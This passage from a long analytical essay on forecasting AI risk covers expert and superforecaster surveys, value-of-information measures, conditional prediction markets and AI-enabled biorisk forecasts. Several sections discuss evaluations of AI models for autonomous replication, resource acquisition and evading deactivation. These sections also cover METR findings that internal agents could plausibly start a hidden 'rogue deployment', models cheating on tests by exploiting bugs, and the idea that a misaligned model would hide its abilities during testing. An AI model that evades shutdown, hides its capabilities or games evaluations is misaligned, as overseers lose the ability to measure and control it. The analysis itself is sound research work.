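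A forecaster who reads the rules closely should therefore expect "yes" more often than if the question matched the original worry, and should learn less from a "yes". A forecaster who reads only the title may give "yes" too low a probability and read too much into it if it happens.

The question about aligned AGI has a different flaw. It resolves "yes" if, by 2070, no AI system is both highly capable and judged aligned by experts. This happens if every AGI is dangerous, but also if nobody builds one. On average, the experts multiplied their estimated probability of extinction by 1.5 after a "yes". The superforecasters multiplied theirs by 0.8, probably because they read "yes" as a sign that AGI had not arrived. Splitting the question in two would have separated these cases.

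Even a well-worded question can mix two effects. An alarming incident is evidence that AI is dangerous, but it may also frighten governments into acting. Will Aldred, a reader, raised this objection with the Forecasting Research Institute, asking why experts thought a warning shot would make extinction more likely. The institute replied that only four to six experts had rated each question, and that they might not expect this kind of incident to provoke a useful response. In another of its projects, a similar group of worried participants said that a series of incidents with many deaths or heavy damage would lower their estimate. So changing the type of incident may reverse the direction of the update, and a conditional probability alone doesn't show how much of the update comes from the evidence and how much from the expected response.

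### What people say they would learn

VOI is calculated entirely from a forecaster's own beliefs. Someone convinced that a computer's victory at chess foretells extinction would give a chess question a high VOI, even if that belief is unfounded. VOI also doesn't measure whether forecasters later update as they said they would, which can be tested only after questions resolve.

The ratings were also unstable. Across the questions resolving by 2030, the correlation between the superforecasters' one-minute scores and their considered scores two months later was 0.03. All of them scored the question on deep-learning revenue at zero in the quick round, but it ranked second among the 2030 questions in the considered round. The person who gave a 25% probability to administrative disempowerment had earlier given 1.8% under identical wording. For questions resolving later, the correlation was 0.99,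 but this probably reflects one extreme answer that did not change, since the correlations were between 0.1 and 0.4 without the two highest-scoring questions.

The superforecasters' starting estimates of extinction risk also changed. In early 2024, seven of them gave probabilities for all 16 combinations of answers to four high-scoring questions. They said that four bad answers would make extinction about 11 times as likely, and four good ones would cut the risk by about 70%. But their average estimate of extinction had already risen from 0.25% to 0.94%, because two of them had roughly quadrupled their estimates while the four questions were still open, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. The superforecasters had expected the shutdown of a power-seeking AI to multiply their estimates by only 2.4 on average.

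McCaslin and colleagues noticed that interviewees tended to propose dramatic, improbable events instead of likelier, duller ones, and thought that their interview technique might have encouraged this. The superforecasters gave the question about a million deaths, for example, only a 6% chance of resolving "yes", and if it does, the warning will come after a million people have died.

More forecasters would reduce the influence of any one person. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) opened the exercise to the public, with the ultimate question, four of the near-term questions, and four pairs of questions on how likely extinction is if each event does or doesn't happen. But a larger crowd has no more incentive to think carefully about extinction when answering those pairs than the original eight forecasters, who received a flat fee.

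### A test against market prices

When the ultimate question has a meaningful market price, researchers can directly observe how the price changes once the answer to a crux becomes known. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) gave eight AI models 293 Polymarket questions, excluding sport, crypto and weather. For each question, a model read up to ten news articles and proposed a crux that should resolve within a window of at most 30 days. Another AI model then worked out the crux's answer and when it became known. The score was the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the average market prices in the 24 hours before and the 24 hours after that moment.

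Each crux resolves only one way, so a single price movement isn't enough to measure its VOI. Averaging price movements over many cruxes can give their average VOI, provided that prices don't drift in a predictable direction and other news doesn't obscure the effect.

Claude Opus 4.6 did best, averaging 0.016 bits. A moment chosen at random scored 0.007, and the best moment in hindsight scored 0.129. Only three of the eight models did significantly better than random timing. All eight date from the spring of 2026 or earlier, and scores correlated strongly with general capability (r = 0.90), so newer models would probably do better.

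Small differences in a crux's wording had large effects on its score. After thieves stole jewels from the Louvre in October 2025, one market asked whether any would be returned by the end of the year. A crux about whether police would identify or arrest a suspect scored 0.135 bits, because the price jumped from about 24% to 43% when they made two arrests. A crux that required a suspect to be both arrested and charged scored 0.002, because the charges came four days later, when traders had already reacted to the arrests. The charges were relevant to the jewels' return but added little new information. The writer of an early-warning question about AI has the same reason to ask about the first public sign of trouble rather than the official finding that follows.

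A crux can move the price and still not predict the outcome. Across all the models, 32.4% of cruxes resolved "yes" when the ultimate question did, compared with 29.5% when it resolved "no", a difference that could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.18). This test is harsh, because a crux whose "yes" makes the ultimate event less likely counts against the total even if it is highly informative. In a fairer test, other AI forecasters were given the answers to the cruxes from Claude Opus 4.6, and their average Brier score improved from 0.198 to 0.176. The best cruxes were therefore informative, but no such check is possible for extinction.

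### Automating the question writers

Producing a shortlist of just 13 questions took more than 20 interviews and a team of writers. McCaslin and colleagues suggested that AI might take over some of this work, and Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, have since automated the writing and resolving of questions on current affairs.

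Their system starts from news articles and company forecasts. AI agents search the web, propose questions and add resolution criteria. Other agents then check each question for quality, ambiguity and whether an AI could resolve it. From 2,500 starting texts, the system drafted 14,073 questions and kept 1,499. Several AI agents later resolved these by searching the web.

An expert forecaster then checked 100 of the questions by hand, spending an average of 13 minutes on each. The researchers estimate from this sample that about 3.9% of the questions need annulling, compared with about 8% on Metaculus, and that the system resolves about 4.9% wrongly. Because the sample is small, the true error rate could plausibly be from 1.6% to 9.8%. Outside forecasters who read 149 of the questions accepted about three quarters, called 17% trivial or uninteresting, and rejected 8% as flawed.

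These error rates are tolerable for ordinary questions, but false alarms matter more for rare events, as they do with a human judge. If the system wrongly reported "yes" for 1% of the events that don't happen, about half of its "yes" answers on events with a 1% chance would be false. It is unlikely to report a million deaths that didn't occur, but it could easily misread an ambiguous report that a company had disabled a misbehaving model. The agents also struggled to confirm that an obscure event had not happened, and most questions about AI incidents would resolve "no".

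The system's questions also all resolved within about three months, and none of its checks tested whether an answer would bear on a distant outcome. But in one experiment, Bosse and colleagues had an agent write three to five informative subquestions for each of 500 questions. Forecasts of the subquestions improved the Brier score on the main questions from 0.141 to 0.132, though the research for the subquestions took place two days later, so fresher news may explain part of the gain. For extinction, an AI system could draft hundreds of candidate questions in the same way, but choosing among them by VOI would still require someone's estimate of P(U|c).

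## Dangerous-capability evaluations as a test of opposing views on AI risk

A question can have a high VOI for two people who disagree without reducing their disagreement. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute looked for near-term questions that would bring people with opposing views on AI risk closer to agreement. The best one depended on a capability evaluation, a test of whether an AI model can do a specified task. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the results in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

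### Eight weeks of argument

The project was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find evidence that would change their minds. The 11 sceptics, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, had all put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field, and the organizers expected them to answer above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended some of this group.

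The ultimate question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. That meant either extinction or a collapse that kept the world's population below one million or its annual output below $1 trillion for at least a million years. This is far more extreme than an AI catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity.

Participants argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with an opponent and tried to summarize the opponent's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six attributed the change to the public and political reaction to AI after the release of GPT-4.

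In a survey at the end, each side could summarize most of the other's best arguments, so simple misunderstanding probably doesn't explain their disagreement. But a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary pointed out that the sceptics' account of the concerned group's case omitted its first argument, that many things must go right for humanity to survive.

### Value of discrimination

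The organizers and participants came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. They turned the most promising into 33 questions meant to take ten minutes each to forecast and four meant to take about an hour each. For each question, participants estimated how likely a "yes" was and how likely an existential catastrophe would be given a "yes".

Rosenberg and colleagues then calculated each question's value of discrimination (VOD), the expected fall in disagreement between two people once the question resolves. If one person's probability of catastrophe is a and the other's is b, their disagreement is the Kullback–Leibler divergence taken in both directions and added up, which simplifies to

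D(a, b) = (a − b) × ln[a(1 − b) / (b(1 − a))]

The value of discrimination is

VOD = D now − [w × D if yes + (1 − w) × D if no]

Here w is a compromise between the two people's probabilities of a "yes", based on the geometric mean of their odds. In the study's own example, Alice is 99% sure that AGI is coming and Bob thinks it only 1% likely:

| | Alice's risk estimate | Bob's risk estimate | Disagreement |
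|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 60% | 1% | 2.95 |
| If AGI arrives | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| If it doesn't | 60% | 0.4% | 3.53 |

Odds of 99 to 1 and 1 to 99 average to even odds, so w is 50%. The expected disagreement is 1.77, which gives a VOD of about 1.19, or 40% of the present disagreement.

The example works only because Alice and Bob disagree about whether AGI is coming. A crux can have a positive VOD only if the two people give it different probabilities. Each person's current estimate is the average of the estimates they expect to hold after learning the answer, weighted by the probability they give each answer. If both people use the same weights, the expected gap between their estimates can't be smaller than the current gap.

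The answer to a question should also be expected to bring the two sides' forecasts closer together. Among questions resolving by 2030, the concerned group expected to learn most from whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates of the risk. In the median pair for this question, a concerned participant at 30% would fall to 15% after a "yes" and rise to about 34% after a "no". The sceptic would stay near zero either way and thought a "yes" much less likely. A compromise between their probabilities therefore gives "no" more weight than the concerned participant does, and the pair's expected disagreement grows by about 10%.

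### The leading crux

The question with the highest VOD concerned ARC Evals, an organization that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities and now calls itself METR. A "yes" requires that by 31 December 2030 "the ARC Evals project, or a project with similar objectives" will "conclude that state-of-the-art AI models have the ability to" do three things:

| Ability, in the question's words | What the rules add |
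|---|---|
| "devise effective strategies for autonomous replication" | Detailed, workable plans for copying themselves without direct human help |
| "effectively acquire resources" | Getting what they need to run and replicate, independently |
| "successfully evade being deactivated when operating 'in the wild'" | Resisting shutdown outside a controlled environment |

The evaluator can test under real conditions or in a close simulation, and it applies its own standard of what counts as effective. If several evaluators disagree, a panel determines what most of them believe.

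There were 121 ways to pair a sceptic with a concerned participant. This question, in its ten-minute and one-hour versions, was the best convergent crux for 49 of those pairs, while the runner-up was best for only seven. The group medians for the one-hour version were:

| | Chance of "yes" | Risk after "yes" | Risk after "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 1% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Concerned | 25% | 25% | 22.8% |

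Sceptics generally distrusted theoretical arguments for AI risk but said a demonstration would sway them. One, under the alias Kim, would raise their forecast from 0.02% to 5%, because a self-copying AI could work in secret after a single mistake or malicious act. Another, James, was unimpressed, noting that a model might only just pass, that the question doesn't require it to harm anyone, and that a "yes" would probably lead people to strengthen their safeguards.

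A "no" would mildly reassure the concerned group, since it would mean years of further progress without these abilities being discovered. Its members disagreed about what a "yes" would mean, which helps explain why their median estimate after a "yes" is no higher than their initial 25%. Five would raise their estimates by 5 to 20 percentage points. But Ume, who started at 60%, would drop to 3%, reasoning that a capable misaligned system would be unlikely to reveal such abilities in a test, so a model that did so would probably be aligned.

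### Why it would close only 5% of the gap

The study's headline figure comes from the pair with the median result, a sceptic called Blake and a concerned participant called Yael:

| | Combined probability | Blake's estimate | Yael's estimate | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | n/a | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| After "yes" | 22% | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| After "no" | 78% | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

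By the formula, their disagreement is 1.135 now and 1.074 in expectation, a fall of just over 5%. Rosenberg and colleagues also give the fall as 1.22 percentage points, but they appear to have calculated that as 5.35% of 22.7. Averaging the two gaps directly gives 21.7 points, a fall of about one point from 22.7.

A "yes" would widen the gap between Yael and Blake, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake only slightly more. All the expected convergence comes from a "no", which would reassure Yael. It also depends on Blake's lower probability of a "yes", which is 15% compared with Yael's 31.5%. At Yael's probability, the expected gap is 22.7 points, the same as today.

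The sceptics' low starting estimates also limit how much they can expect those estimates to rise. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently believe there is more than a 10% chance that they will later put it at 1% or more. Most of any expected convergence by 2030 therefore has to come from the concerned group becoming less worried.

### What an evaluation question must fix

Under the 2023 rules, a "no" could mean that a thorough test found nothing, a weak test missed the ability, an evaluator found the ability but couldn't publish, or nobody looked. Suppose Yael's figures assume a test that never misses the ability. If the test would miss it half the time, a "no" should lower Yael's estimate from 22.9% to 21.5%, instead of to 19.4%. If nobody runs the test, the estimate should stay at 22.9%.

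The question therefore has to set a minimum effort to draw out the ability, such as the number of attempts, the tools the model can use and the hours experts spend on it. Otherwise a "no" may reflect the limits of the test. METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before release and could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities. Setting one through testing alone would have required more hard tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

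Some tests may never happen. Ume gave the crux only a 6% chance, partly because evaluators might think it reckless to test for these abilities in a realistic setting. A better rule would void the question if nobody runs a qualifying test, and a separate question could cover whether anyone will run one. But evaluators may test hardest when they already suspect the ability, and a forecast under this rule would then apply only to those cases.

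Publication often depends on the developer. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's (2026) summary of its tests on GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic had the right to veto a review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, but redacted nothing. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, but METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk. Despite redactions like these, a question can still be resolved if it depends only on a published conclusion, but it may not be if it requires the underlying results. Ideally, the developer would agree before testing to let the evaluator publish the answer to the question, whichever it is.

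The question also has to specify the model, because "state-of-the-art AI models" could mean the best models on sale or stronger ones that a developer uses only internally. It should also say whether the model has safeguards, since a model may refuse to do something it is able to do. OpenAI gave METR both the final GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards, and a question could resolve differently for each.

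Naming one evaluator in a question that runs for seven years is risky, as the change from ARC Evals to METR suggests. Accepting any project with similar objectives solves that problem, but then somebody must decide which projects qualify. In 2023 a panel of researchers at Open Philanthropy or a similar group had that role. Two sceptics suspected that safety organizations have an incentive to find danger. If sceptics distrust the evaluator, a "yes" will change their minds less, so both sides should agree on the evaluator in advance.

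The threshold is probably the hardest part of a question to write. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR had extensive private data, so more information doesn't necessarily settle what a threshold means. Numerical thresholds are hard to write too. GPT-5.6 Sol's measured ability on METR's software tasks depended heavily on how METR treated attempts to cheat, such as exploiting bugs in the test, so a question that resolves on such a score has to specify whether a solution obtained by cheating counts. The threshold is easier to state for a fixed exam, such as the virology test that appears in forecasts about epidemics.

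A tighter crux might be whether METR or a named government institute will publicly conclude by the end of 2028 that a model could keep copies of itself running for a week in a simulated company network while a security team tried to remove them. Testers would have to spend at least 500 expert hours on the strongest model at each of four named developers, released or not, with safeguards off. The question would be void if they spent less time on any of the models or if a developer blocked publication. This question is much narrower than the 2023 one, but a "no" would be far more informative.

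### How close the 2023 question is to resolving

METR's assessments from early 2026 come close to a "yes" in some respects but fall well short in others. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that these agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", which METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes as agents running autonomously without people knowing. However, Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery* quotes METR's view that the agents could not have hidden a large rogue deployment from an active investigation by the company.

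That leaves the third ability, evading deactivation, as the main obstacle, and "plausibly" is weaker than the firm conclusion the question requires. But the assessment is already out of date. By June, Claude Mythos 5 solved tasks that no public model METR had previously evaluated could solve. With four years left, the sceptics' 1% looks much too low, and even the concerned group's 25% may be too low.

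How the question resolves could easily depend on its wording. The rules define "in the wild" as outside a controlled environment, but close simulations also count. It is unclear whether a rogue deployment on a developer's own servers would count, because it isn't a simulation and may not be outside a controlled environment. The rules also don't specify whom a model has to evade or for how long, although evading an inattentive operator for an hour is much easier than evading a security team's search for a month.

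The first ability requires only a workable plan for replication, so a model could have it without copying itself. The question also uses the plural "models," so it is unclear whether a single model must have all three abilities, and a panel could reasonably decide either way.

Real incidents might settle some of this, but they can also be hard to interpret. In September 2026, METR's president, Chris Painter, told a Senate subcommittee that policymakers need reliable information about what people have actually observed from AI systems (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). He testified about incidents involving AI agents, including one that affected OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face. An incident on the open internet would be "in the wild" by any definition, but if people shut the agent down quickly, it would be poor evidence of an ability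 to evade deactivation. An evaluator would still have to judge whether the agent had that ability before the question could be resolved.

### Poor questions or a disagreement about later decades

Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that better questions might have closed more of the gap, and several of theirs were clearly weak. Both groups thought it mattered whether AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek resources and avoid shutdown. But a question about four peer-reviewed demonstrations of this had no value to the median member of either group. One participant thought such demonstrations would be easy to produce, and another said the answer depended entirely on who was judging.

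Participants may also have imagined different events for the same question. After a "yes" on resisting shutdown, a worried person might picture an AI defying a government, while a sceptic might picture a technicality. More precise wording would reduce that difference, and more time might too. The concerned group's median estimate if two escalating AI disasters occurred was 37% when they spent ten minutes on the question and 17% when they spent an hour. The study did not ask how people would update if several cruxes resolved "yes" together, which could change their estimates much more than any single one.

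The other explanation is that the two sides mainly disagree about what happens after 2030. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI will outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045 (median), and the sceptics by 2450. Even the earlier date is 15 years after the cruxes resolve.

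The groups came closer when the organizers asked about a wider set of bad outcomes, including extinction, a halving of the population and very low human wellbeing:

| When a bad outcome from AI occurs | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Not in the next 1,000 years | 70% | 60% |

These medians suggest a disagreement about timing, but they overstate the agreement because they combine extinction with milder outcomes. Forecasts for the next thousand years also deserve little trust.

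The two sides also disagree about what counts as evidence. Each group's most informative question by 2030 was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary thought the concerned side might rely on long theoretical arguments simply because it has to explain why the future will differ from the past. Another replied that such arguments are usually wrong, and that their failure to persuade good forecasters counts heavily against them. A capability test could avoid part of this dispute, but it wouldn't show how a dangerous ability could lead to extinction.

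Better wording would help but, judging by the concerned group's estimates, probably wouldn't close most of the gap. Suppose someone puts the risk at 25% and thinks there is a 25% chance that a thorough evaluation finds the dangerous abilities by 2030. For a "no" to halve that estimate, the person would have to put the risk at about 63% after a "yes". Yael put it at 30.5% after a "yes" and 19.4% after a "no". Some of the remaining worry may reflect doubts about the test, but most probably concerns dangers that Yael expects to appear later.

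## Conditional forecasts of AI-enabled epidemics

The 2023 crux is still open, but a survey published in 2025 included an evaluation question that AI models settled within months. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters how likely people were to cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. That is about one eight-thousandth of the death toll in an AI catastrophe. Respondents then gave new probabilities for 13 scenarios in which language models gained some ability, and for others that added safeguards. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports these medians for the experts:

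| What the experts assumed | Risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| Nothing further | 0.3% |
| In early 2026, AI matches the best of five expert teams on a virology test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and mandatory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

The forecast in the last row assumes that developers keep the weights of leading models private, so that nobody can download a model and remove its protections, and that they stop users from tricking models into ignoring their rules. It also assumes that major economies require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. The 0.4% is a reduction from 1.25%, not from the 1.5% for the virology test.

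In the second and third rows, the median is higher if a model does well in an exam than if half of non-experts can make influenza, even though the influenza condition sounds far more dangerous. Perhaps respondents took a high exam score as a sign of much broader abilities, or perhaps medians this small are too noisy to rank.

As in the conditional trees, an expert's answers must also be consistent with each other. She can forecast 0.3% overall and 1.5% given the exam result only if she puts the chance of that result at 20% or less.

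### A threshold passed at least five years early

The exam is the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 279 questions about laboratory methods and failed experiments. The median respondent expected no model to match the best expert team on it until after 2030. In April 2025, the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 model already had. Models had probably also reached a second threshold from the survey, which concerned long written answers about creating biological threats.

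Someone who held the median expert's views and learned only that a model had passed should have raised their estimate of the annual probability of such an epidemic from 0.3% to 1.5%. Since each such epidemic kills at least 100,000 people, the increase of 1.2 percentage points adds at least 1,200 expected deaths a year.

The experts misjudged by five years or more how hard the exam would be for AI, so they may also have misjudged what a pass would imply. That is a reason to discount their 1.5% figure. An expert who assumed that only a system with a practical understanding of laboratory work could pass should lower the 1.5% on learning that o3 had passed. The exam tests knowledge, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which gives results for a newer model called Beam, cautions that it doesn't measure the ability to carry out biological misuse from start to finish. But the experts presumably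 understood this when they answered, so it isn't a reason to discount their figure afterwards.

### Whether forecasters changed their minds

Later in 2025, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists a similar question in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median was still 0.3%, even though their definition also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. So the exam result doesn't seem to have raised informed estimates fivefold. But this was a new sample, and some of its members may not have heard about o3. The middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, so the median is a poor guide to any individual's estimate.

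The main purpose of that survey was to predict a laboratory trial. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that resemble the making of a virus. Everyone could use the internet, and a random half could also use leading AI models with some safeguards off. The table compares the share who completed all three core tasks with the median predictions:

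| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |

Five of 76 people succeeded without AI, and four of 77 succeeded with it. With so few successes, the result is compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6. People with AI got further on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. The trial is therefore weak evidence about how much the AI models helped, and because they date from the summer of 2025, it is even weaker evidence about later models.

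Three months after the first survey, 65 of the forecasters answered again, this time knowing the trial's result. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the epidemic risk, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Parry and colleagues also asked about a hypothetical repeat of the trial in which 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without it. The median estimate for that case was 0.7%.

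That is hard to reconcile with the earlier survey. A trial in which AI made novices five times as likely to succeed should be more alarming than a high exam score, yet the trial roughly doubled the estimate, while the exam score had multiplied it by five. The surveys had different respondents, which may explain some of the discrepancy. But by the second survey, models had already passed the exam and no epidemic had followed. I suspect the earlier survey's 1.5% was partly a reaction to how remote passing the exam still seemed.

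Breaking the problem into steps makes such judgements easier to inspect. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) models epidemics started by lone attackers by multiplying estimates of how many people could make a virus, how many would try, and how often an attack would spread. If AI enabled another 10% of science and engineering graduates to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped attackers to plan, the model's estimate of annual risk would rise from 0.15% to 1.0% (90% range 0.15% to 13%). The median estimates from eleven reviewers were 0.1% and 0.6%. These increases are similar to those in the expert survey, but Righetti also worked on that survey and on the laboratory trial, so they are not independent confirmation.

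### Safeguards since the survey

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a new policy on screening DNA orders. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, scientists with federal life-sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers, which must screen every order of 50 or more DNA letters and verify their customers. The policy takes full effect in October 2027, just before the year the forecasts cover. The survey probably didn't prompt the policy, because the executive order that called for it set a deadline of about August 2025, a month after the study came out.

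The policy falls well short of the screening that the experts assumed when they answered 0.4%. It doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, and bills that would cover them are still before Congress. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describes parallel efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand, and expects access to the American market to give foreign suppliers a reason to screen. The experts also assumed that model weights would be private, which is a more distant prospect. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out that anyone can already adapt open models in private, outside any regulatory regime.

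### Ten quiet years would prove almost nothing

Suppose ten years pass without a human-caused epidemic of this size. The chance of that is 0.997¹⁰, or 97%, if the annual risk is 0.3%, and 0.985¹⁰, or 86%, if it is 1.5%. The quiet decade favours the lower rate by

(0.997 / 0.985)¹⁰ ≈ 1.13 to 1

Someone initially undecided between the two rates would end up 53% confident in the lower one. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 in its favour would take about 247 years without such an epidemic, and AI would change during that time. The survey's forecasts cover only 2028, and a year without such an epidemic favours the lower rate by 1.012 to 1.

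An epidemic would be more informative, favouring the higher rate by 5 to 1, but only if investigators could agree on its cause. Scientists still disagree about whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory. Even if the cause were agreed, one epidemic wouldn't show that AI had raised the risk, because nobody could observe the same year without capable models.

### Bets that end in a refund

With an ordinary question, a frightening forecast can look wrong because it led governments to prevent the event it predicted. Conditional questions can avoid this problem. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) recommends giving a separate forecast for each possible response, which can remain correct whichever response follows. However, observers can check only the forecast for the response that occurs.

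Conditional prediction markets cancel bets when the condition isn't met. Dynomight's *Prediction market does not imply causation* gives an example in which one trader bets $9 against another's $1 that carbon emissions will rise if a treaty becomes law. If it doesn't become law, both get their money back. If the market settles at those odds, traders think there is a 90% chance that emissions will rise if the treaty becomes law.

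Because bets are refunded if the condition isn't met, traders have little reason to research unlikely conditions. Research that would earn a trader $100 if the condition were met is worth an average of $50 if the condition has a 50% chance and $1 if it has a 1% chance, and her stake is tied up in the meantime. Survey respondents have the same incentive, though they spend time instead of money. Most respondents in the biorisk survey thought the virology result was years away, so they had little reason to think hard about what would follow if it came by early 2026.

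Refunds can even reward lying when a decision-maker acts on the forecasts. Suppose a government will adopt whichever of two screening rules forecasters think likelier to work. Rule A stands at 80% and rule B at 70%. A forecaster agrees about B but believes that A's true chance is only 60%. If she reports 60%, the government picks B, her forecast about A is void, and she earns nothing. If she reports 71%, the government still picks A, and her expected gain in logarithmic score is

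0.6 × ln(0.71/0.80) + 0.4 × ln(0.29/0.20) = 0.077

She profits, and the country gets the worse rule. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) notes that no scoring rule reliably prevents this if the decision-maker always takes the option with the best forecast.

### "If" and "because"

An honest, well-researched conditional forecast can still mislead readers about cause and effect. People with high vitamin D levels die less often, but as *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* explains, they also tend to be richer and thinner and to smoke less. A bet on whether someone will die should take their vitamin D level into account even if vitamin D does nothing to prevent death. The mask mandates in the COVID-19 tournament posed the same problem.

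The virology forecast could work this way too. Imagine 1,000 equally likely futures. In 100 of them AI progress is fast in every field, and in 900 it is slow. Fast progress makes an epidemic likelier by many routes, while the exam result itself has no effect:

| AI progress | Futures with a pass | Futures without a pass | Epidemic risk, pass or no pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 84 | 16 | 2.1% |
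| Slow | 36 | 864 | 0.1% |

Across all 1,000 futures the average risk is 0.3%. Among the 120 with a pass it is

(84 × 2.1% + 36 × 0.1%) / 120 = 1.5%

and among the rest it is 0.14%. These invented numbers reproduce both of the median expert's answers, yet a developer that trained its models to fail the exam would prevent no epidemics. The hidden common cause is fast progress, which produces both the passes and most of the danger. In reality, virology knowledge probably contributes something to the risk itself, but the survey's medians can't show how much.

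The 1.5% forecast still suits someone who only wants to know how worried to be after a pass. The ambiguity matters more for the 0.4% forecast, because a government choosing a policy needs to know the policy's causal effect. If every major economy screens DNA orders by 2028, there may have just been a terrible scare, or governments may be unusually competent. A scare would make screening look less effective than it is, while unusually competent governments would make it look more effective.

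### Proposed repairs

Choosing at random breaks the link between a decision and its hidden causes, but a decision-maker need not do it every time. dynomight suggests rolling a 20-sided die. If it lands on 1 to 19, everyone gets a refund and the decision-maker chooses freely, and may follow the market. If it lands on 20, the bets count and she chooses between two options by coin flip. She therefore takes the less promising option in about one of every 40 decisions. But because the bets count only one time in 20, bettors again have little reason to put in effort unless the organiser makes the stakes 20 times larger.

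Nobody can assign AI progress at random, and no government will decide a national screening law at random. But researchers can randomise smaller parts of the causal chain, such as access to AI, as Hong and colleagues did in their trial. A forecast of that trial's result is a causal forecast, and it resolves within months. Estimating the risk of an epidemic from novices' success in a laboratory still takes judgement.

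*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) removes the need to sometimes choose at random by paying experts to forecast an observable proxy whose outcome doesn't depend on the decision. The decision-maker can then always choose the option that looks best. The method is only as good as the proxy, and for epidemics nobody has a proxy with a proven connection to the risk.

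A question can also rule out reverse causation by asking about an outcome that comes after the condition. An epidemic in 2028, for example, can't have caused a screening law passed in 2026. But the two could still share a common cause. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* gives the example of Kim Jong-Un remaining in power in North Korea, which could affect both who wins an American election and whether the United States suffers a nuclear attack.

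Another fix is to add the suspected common cause to the question. In the example of the 1,000 futures, asking separately about fast and slow progress would show that a pass makes no difference in either case. But ten such yes-or-no variables produce 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human panel. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) suggests that AI forecasters could work through them cheaply, although AI forecasters have so far done worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones.

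Someone must still choose which variables to hold fixed, and a bad choice can hide a real effect. Suppose virology knowledge is dangerous because it enables more novices to make viruses. A question that holds the number of capable novices fixed would then make the knowledge look harmless. The fixed variables should include whatever influences both the exam result and the risk, and exclude anything the result changes. Experts who disagree about how AI could cause an epidemic will disagree about which variables belong in each group.

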